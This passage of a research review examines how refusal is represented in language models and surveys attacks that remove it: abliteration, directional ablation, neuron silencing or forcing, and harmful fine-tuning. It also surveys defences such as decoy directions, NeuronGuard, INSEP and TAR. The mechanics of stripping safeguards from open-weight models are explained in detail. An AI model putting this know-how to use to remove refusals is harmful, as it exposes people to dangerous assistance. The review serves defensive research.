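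Editing fewer layers sometimes preserved more of the model's other abilities. In Phi-4 Mini, removing the direction from all the earlier layers lowered the MMLU score by 22.4 points. Editing only the selected layers, and only about half of the stream's coordinates, lowered it by 2.0 points. In the other three models, both versions lowered the score by less than 2 points, so the large difference may be specific to Phi.

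### Detecting harm and writing refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, appear to give MLPs a larger role than Siu and colleagues do. They compared 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each pair a base model and the chat model made from it. At every layer, they trained separate simple classifiers on what attention and the MLP had added to the stream, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The attention classifiers had higher average accuracy in all 36 models, with the largest advantage in early layers.

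They measured refusal by converting the stream directly into scores for possible next words. If zᵥ(x) is the score of word v given stream vector x, support for refusal is

S(x) = log Σ exp(zᵥ(x)) over refusal words − log Σ exp(zᵥ(x)) over compliance words

A layer that adds o to the stream x contributes S(x + o) − S(x). The researchers averaged this contribution over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. On this measure, MLPs contributed more than attention in all 18 chat models, and the largest contributions were near the end of the network.

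Siu and colleagues instead measured r̂ᵀo, the projection onto a direction taken from the middle of the network, and considered only the layers before that point. Their analysis therefore excludes many of the MLPs that add most to Weng and colleagues' score. The two measures can also give different results for the same layer. An early attention layer may write strongly along r̂ but not make "sorry" more likely until later layers have processed the signal. A late MLP may raise the score of "sorry" without writing along r̂.

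This division fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. To test whether the two stages are connected, Weng and colleagues ran a model on a harmless prompt and inserted attention outputs recorded on a harmful one. In Qwen3 8B, refusals of 100 harmless prompts rose from 11 to 39. When they also reset later MLP outputs to their original values, refusals fell back to 14. In Gemma 4 12B, refusals rose from 14 to 58 and fell back to 16.

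In a further test on three models, resetting MLPs removed 26 to 83 percent of the change in the refusal score. Resetting attention in the same layers removed at most 19 percent, and in two models it made the change larger. The signal from attention therefore seems to pass through later MLPs before it leads to a refusal. The amount that passes through them varies by model. In Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning turned off, resetting the selected MLPs removed only 11 to 19 percent. This role extends beyond a few special layers, since resetting randomly chosen later MLPs also blocked 30 to 84 percent of the effect in the three models where the researchers tried it.

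Silencing Herring and colleagues' neurons produced a large change in refusal keywords but a smaller change in harmfulness scores. This may be because most of those neurons are in the late MLPs, where Weng and colleagues found the strongest support for refusal words. Silencing them might remove the familiar wording of a refusal more reliably than it makes the model provide harmful help.

### Why the shares differ so much

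The studies' headline figures range from one neuron to almost half of the layers examined. The researchers counted different things and intervened on them in different ways.

| Study | Parts changed | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | One MLP neuron | Force it far past zero | About 92% attack success |
| Herring and colleagues | 0.1% of MLP neurons | Set them to zero | Refusal falls by 32 to 85 points |
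| Chen and colleagues | About 3 to 6% of MLP neurons | Copy activations from a safer model | Over 90% of the safety score restored |
| Siu and colleagues | 28 to 48% of earlier layers | Remove only the component along r̂ | 88 to 101% of the full effect |

These tests would produce different figures even on the same network. In the earlier toy network of eight equal neurons, refusal stops when one neuron is forced or three are silenced, but creating refusal from nothing takes six. Chen and colleagues had to build up safe behaviour in a model that lacked it, which may require more neurons than disrupting it. Their safety score also can't be compared directly with an attack success rate.

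Layers are also much larger units than neurons. In Qwen3 4B, Siu and colleagues selected four attention layers and seven MLP layers. Those MLP layers contain about 68,000 neurons, but the intervention removes only one direction from their combined output. Kazemi and colleagues changed one neuron in the same model and reached 96 to 98 percent attack success by pushing it in the opposite direction to nearly six times its usual size. If the two studies number layers in the same way, that neuron belongs to an MLP layer whose overall contribution to r is negative. The success of the push is therefore poor evidence of how much the neuron's layer normally adds to the refusal direction.

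### What exists before safety training

Base models already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Weng and colleagues found that their classifiers did not become systematically more accurate after chat training, but MLP support for refusal words rose in all 18 pairs. Chat training seems to have improved the recognition of harm less than it strengthened the connection between recognition and refusal.

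The chat models had received their prompts in a special conversation format, which could have caused some of this difference, so Weng and colleagues gave both models in six pairs the same plain text. MLP support for refusal was still stronger in the chat model of every pair, but the share of that support coming from the last quarter of the network rose in only two pairs. In the main comparison, the median share had risen from 23 to 64 percent. The evidence is therefore stronger for the increase in MLP support than for the shift towards late layers.

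Kazemi and colleagues found that their refusal neurons largely separated harmful from harmless prompts in the base versions of four Qwen3 models. In three of these base models, the neuron responded to the harmful words themselves. In the chat versions, it responded strongly after the end of the instruction, just before the model replies. This suggests that training changed when an existing signal appears and what it affects.

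Herring and colleagues compared the 200 top-ranked refusal neurons in two chat models with the top 200 in each model's base version, and found overlaps of only 8.5 and 14 percent. This does not necessarily contradict the result from Kazemi and colleagues, who tested whether particular neurons kept their signal, not whether they ranked highly in both models. A neuron can continue to distinguish harmful prompts while others overtake it in the ranking.

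Herring and colleagues also report that silencing the top-ranked neurons in base models does not meaningfully change refusal. The evidence for this is weak. Most of those models refused so rarely that the rate had little room to fall, and in the two that refused most, it fell from 35 to 21 percent and from 20 to 16 percent.

*SafeEvo* (2026) reports a much clearer effect. Its base models refused 15 to 48 percent of harmful requests, and disabling a selected circuit containing less than 1 percent of the parameters reduced refusal to almost zero. The difference may be due to how the components were selected. The *SafeEvo* circuits could produce refusals by themselves, whereas Herring and colleagues chose neurons because they responded differently to harmful prompts. In a base model, many neurons that respond to harmful prompts may have little connection to the few that produce a refusal.

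## What the two accounts imply for making refusal hard to remove

### What happens to altered models

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, cite earlier work that counted thousands of publicly hosted models with refusal removed. Automated tools now carry out the edit, so it takes little expertise. Newer models do not consistently resist it better. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compared five pairs of older and newer models after direction-based edits, and the difference in how much refusal the newer model kept ranged from 1 point less to 37 points more.

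Abliteration, often described as removing refusals and changing nothing else, can also change a model's answers to questions it never refused. Fafuła compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with abliterated versions from a single publisher. Each model read the same analysts' reports on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and made weekly predictions of whether each share would rise or fall. The unedited models made all 10,800 of their predictions without refusing, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Yet the abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often.

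On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. Both edited models used fewer words of doubt when prompted to criticise their own prediction, but Fafuła chose the list of such words only after the runs. Some side effects are to be expected from an edit that changes so much of the network, but with two pairs of models and one task, it is hard to say which ones other models would show.

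Fafuła also had to discard a first run of the edited Gemma because its published files formatted prompts differently from the original model's. Someone who downloads an altered model may therefore get changes unrelated to the refusal direction.

### Spreading refusal over more neurons

If a small set of neurons carries refusal, a developer can protect those neurons or train others to carry it too. The SafeNeuron method does both by freezing the safety neurons during preference training, which encourages the model to build refusal into other neurons. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan et al., 2026) objects that SafeNeuron identifies the safety neurons only once, although training can change which neurons matter.

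At each layer, NeuronGuard trains a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and marks the 5 percent of neurons that most strongly indicate harm. It then switches those neurons off and trains the model to refuse without them, while keeping the model's output close to what it would be with them on. Every 200 training steps, it refits the classifiers and marks a new set, which pushes refusal into neurons that did not carry it before.

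Gao and colleagues tested the trained models by pruning their safety neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, attacks then succeeded 89 percent of the time without a defence, 22 percent with SafeNeuron and 4 percent with NeuronGuard. When they replaced NeuronGuard's repeated search with SafeNeuron's single search, attacks succeeded 29 percent of the time, so most of NeuronGuard's advantage seems to come from repeating the search.

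Gao and colleagues also prove that their training lowers an upper bound on attack success. The proof treats a layer with s safety neurons as offering an attacker s independent chances, each of which succeeds with probability α. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − α)ˢ

If training has switched off a share ρ of those neurons, only the remaining (1 − ρ)s count in the proof. With s = 10, α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8, the probability falls from 89 to 36 percent. The proof assumes independence, which is reasonable if the attacker disables neurons separately, but not if the attacker edits every neuron's write vector at once. It also assumes that the attacker changes only safety neurons, so it does not cover abliteration.

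### Why more neurons may not stop directional ablation

In the toy network of eight equal neurons, silencing three stops refusal. If training creates eight more neurons that also add 1 along r̂ on harmful prompts, the total rises from 8 to 16, and an attacker has to silence eleven neurons to bring it down to the threshold of 5. Directional ablation still reduces the total to 0, however many neurons contribute to it.

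Giving the new neurons different write vectors is not enough either. Directional ablation changes the difference in means from r to

r − r̂(r̂ᵀr) = 0

The average residual stream for harmful prompts therefore becomes the same as the average for harmless prompts at the layer where the attacker measured r, no matter how many write vectors contributed to the difference.

Suppose two neurons write equally strongly in perpendicular directions. If both respond to every harmful prompt, r is the sum of their outputs, and removing it removes both. If one responds only to prompts about fraud and the other only to prompts about weapons, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common, r points halfway between the two neurons' directions. Removing r then leaves half of each neuron's signal along its own direction, which may be enough for the model to refuse. Within a layer, extra neurons therefore make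 refusal hardest to remove when they write in different directions and respond to different prompts.

NeuronGuard could produce neurons like this, since its training does not tie new safety neurons to the old direction. Measuring how much the new neurons contribute to r̂ᵀx would help show whether it does. Five of the six attacks Gao and colleagues tested use adversarial prompts and the sixth prunes neurons, so they did not test directional ablation.

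### Training refusal to survive ablation

If the direction account is right, a developer should make refusal survive the loss of r̂ or make r̂ hard to estimate. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried the first by changing how models word their refusals. They suspected that short, formulaic refusals produce a concentrated signal that is easy to remove. They therefore trained three models on 4,289 harmful prompts paired with longer replies, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal and the ethical reasons for it. The training data also included 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers.

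After abliteration, the trained models still refused 91 to 97 percent of harmful questions, while the ordinary versions refused 14 to 21 percent. Abliteration also damaged the trained models more. It lowered the MMLU score of the trained Llama-2 7B by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 points for the ordinary version.

Abu Shairah and colleagues think that longer refusals spread the signal over more dimensions. But the result could also come from the timing of the measurement. Abliteration usually estimates the refusal direction just before the reply, when a model that has learned to begin with a neutral overview may not yet be preparing to refuse. If so, the defence would depend on the attacker estimating the direction too early.

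Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, instead include ablation in training. Their abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) removes the current refusal direction at each step and trains the model to make harmful text less likely with that direction removed. In Gemma 3 1B, this lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93 to 49 percent, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0 to 11 percent.

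### Hiding the direction

Muhamed and colleagues leave the existing refusal mechanism in place and try to mislead the attacker about where it is. Their method, Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), takes MLP neurons that contribute little to the model and makes them respond to the refusal direction. It gives them large write vectors at right angles to that direction. If a neuron reads a component a along r̂, its new activation is

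βa²σ(βa)

where β is a positive constant and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The activation stays small when a is negative and grows with the square of a when a is large and positive. Harmful prompts therefore produce a large decoy signal, and the difference in means points mostly towards the decoy.

Suppose early layers add 40 along a decoy direction and later layers add 4 along the true refusal direction. At the later layers, the difference in means has a cosine of only 0.1 with the true direction. The standard attack removes a separately estimated direction at every layer, so the decoy may already be gone when the later layers add their refusal signal. In that case, ablation at the later layers removes only about 1 percent of the signal. If the decoy is still present, ablation removes the whole shift, including all 4 units of refusal. A low cosine is therefore not enough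 to protect refusal. Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on the overlap between the attacker's directions and the true ones, but that limit does not rule out the second case.

In Llama 3 8B, DDO lowered the average attack success rate from 85 to 1.8 percent. Decoys with random write directions lowered it only to 72 percent, so optimising those directions matters. Muhamed and colleagues also tested a version of DDO with more varied decoys against an attacker who repeatedly estimated and removed new directions, but the success rate still reached 65 percent. With the best defence that requires retraining the model, it was 58 percent.

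*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) presents AMRA, which disguises the refusal signal instead of adding a decoy. AMRA edits the matrices that write refusal to the residual stream so that they write random substitute vectors, then adjusts later layers to read the substitutes. After ablation, Gemma 2 9B refused much more often with AMRA than without it, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 56 to 34 percent. Truong warns that AMRA is useless if the original weights are already public, because an attacker can edit those instead. The same is true of any defence that a developer adds after releasing the weights.

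Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to make harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction, so that the difference in means carries little information. Writing p for r̂ᵀx, they measure separation as

d = (mean p on harmful prompts − mean p on harmless prompts)² / (variance of p on harmful prompts + variance of p on harmless prompts)

If the means are 10 and 2 and both variances are 1, d is 32. If the means are 6 and 5 and both variances are 4, d is 0.125, and many prompts of the two kinds have similar values of p. Each training step selects the prompts that are easiest to separate, estimates r̂ again and lowers d. Training also preserves the model's original refusals and its answers to harmless requests, so refusal has to depend on something that remains after r̂ is removed.

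INSEP lowered Qwen2.5 7B's harm score after standard ablation from 0.801 to 0.052. A classifier assigns this score, from 0 to 1, by rating how far a reply complies with a harmful request.

### When a low harm score means a broken model

A model that produces gibberish, dodges questions or refuses everything will get a low harm score. Brugere and colleagues therefore combine harm with measures of how well the model still works:

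(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU accuracy / original MMLU accuracy)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well formed, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Taking the minimum prevents a good result on one measure from hiding a bad result on another.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B. Heretic is an automated tool that searches for an effective edit. The combined score uses the average harm over five attacks.

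| Defence | Harm, standard ablation | Harm, Heretic | Coherence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.990 | 0.471 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.171 | 1.000 | 0.864 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.598 | 0.978 | 0.607 |
| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.538 | 0.416 |

AMRA has the lowest harm scores, but nearly half its replies are malformed, and its combined score is lower than the undefended model's. On Llama 3.2 1B, another defence reached a harm score of 0.003 but refused 86 percent of harmless requests.

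Across eight models, INSEP had an average combined score of 0.799, compared with 0.469 without a defence. The choice of attacks somewhat favours INSEP, because one of the five forces the model to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement, and only INSEP includes training against this. The attackers also estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlap with INSEP's training data, though Brugere and colleagues report that the defence held when they used separate prompts.

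A more serious gap is that none of the attackers optimised a direction against the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with ordinary models. Such a direction might still remove refusal even when INSEP has made the difference in means uninformative.

### Protection against one attack but not the other

Hiding the refusal direction does not necessarily protect the neurons that produce refusal. Because DDO leaves the original mechanism in place, pushing a single neuron far from its normal value, as Kazemi and colleagues did, might still stop refusal. Muhamed and colleagues tested an attacker who searches for the decoy neurons and zeroes them, and this restored only part of the attack's original success. The test shows that the decoys are hard to find, but it does not show what would happen if an attacker targeted the refusal neurons.

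Brugere and colleagues list the attacks used in the original evaluations of eight earlier defences, including ART, AMRA and the longer refusals of Abu Shairah and colleagues. Neither those attacks nor the five that Brugere and colleagues used on INSEP silence safety neurons. Gao and colleagues tested neuron pruning but not directional ablation. None of these studies therefore shows that a single defence can withstand both kinds of attack.

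### Fine-tuning as a separate threat

Someone who has the model's weights can also train it further, and even harmless data can weaken refusal. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-chat 7B on 100 ordinary examples, the attack success rate reached 94 percent. They then tried freezing the weights that mattered most for safety during fine-tuning, a defense that follows from the neuron account. With 67 percent of all weights frozen, the attack success rate was still 89 percent. Freezing helped more when they used only 10 examples, lowering the rate from 53 to 23 percent.

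Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Freezing also has a practical limit. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can enforce it, but anyone with a copy of the weights can unfreeze them.

Defences against directional ablation do not solve the problem of harmful fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues left harmful fine-tuning out of their main comparison because it did not distinguish between defences. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 1B, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning produced a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without a defence. Four of the seven defences scored worse than the undefended model. Muhamed and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from the attacks that DDO is meant to resist.

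Other defences are designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, and Kuo and colleagues tested whether abliteration could defeat two of them. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to still refuse afterwards. SEAM trains the model so that learning harmful material damages its general abilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, abliteration raised attack success on the BeaverTails test from 2 to 73 percent with SEAM, and from 5 to 26 percent with TAR. The TAR model resisted better, but its MMLU accuracy was only 47 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

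Kuo and colleagues tried 96 edits and counted a request as answered if any of the edited models answered it, so these figures overstate what a single edit can do. One edit, chosen on separate prompts, succeeded 58 percent of the time against SEAM but only 6 percent against TAR. Combining defences gave partial protection against both threats. With TAR and ART together, fine-tuning succeeded on 43 percent of requests and abliteration on 67 percent.

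### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection requires removing harmful knowledge, because a defence that only strengthens refusal leaves the knowledge available to anyone who gets past it. Kazemi and colleagues' work supports treating refusal and harmful knowledge separately. They identify concept neurons that encode harmful knowledge, in addition to refusal neurons, and they made models produce harmful content in reply to innocent prompts by amplifying a single concept neuron.

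If a model never learned the dangerous material, removing its refusal should reveal less. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an experiment in which removing a direction raised unsafe compliance from 10 to 47 percent but barely improved the model's ability on a security task, where its score rose from 0.46 to 0.50. The same paper cites tests of a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which building safety into pretraining, the stage where a model learns most of its knowledge, gave the greatest resistance to abliteration. Those tests measured whether refusal survived, not how much dangerous knowledge the model lacked.

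Leaving material out of the training data also makes a model less useful for legitimate work, because much of what helps an attacker in biology or computer security also helps researchers and defenders. Someone with the weights can also restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model or adding documents to its prompt. But they first have to find that material, whereas abliteration gives them access to what the model already knows.
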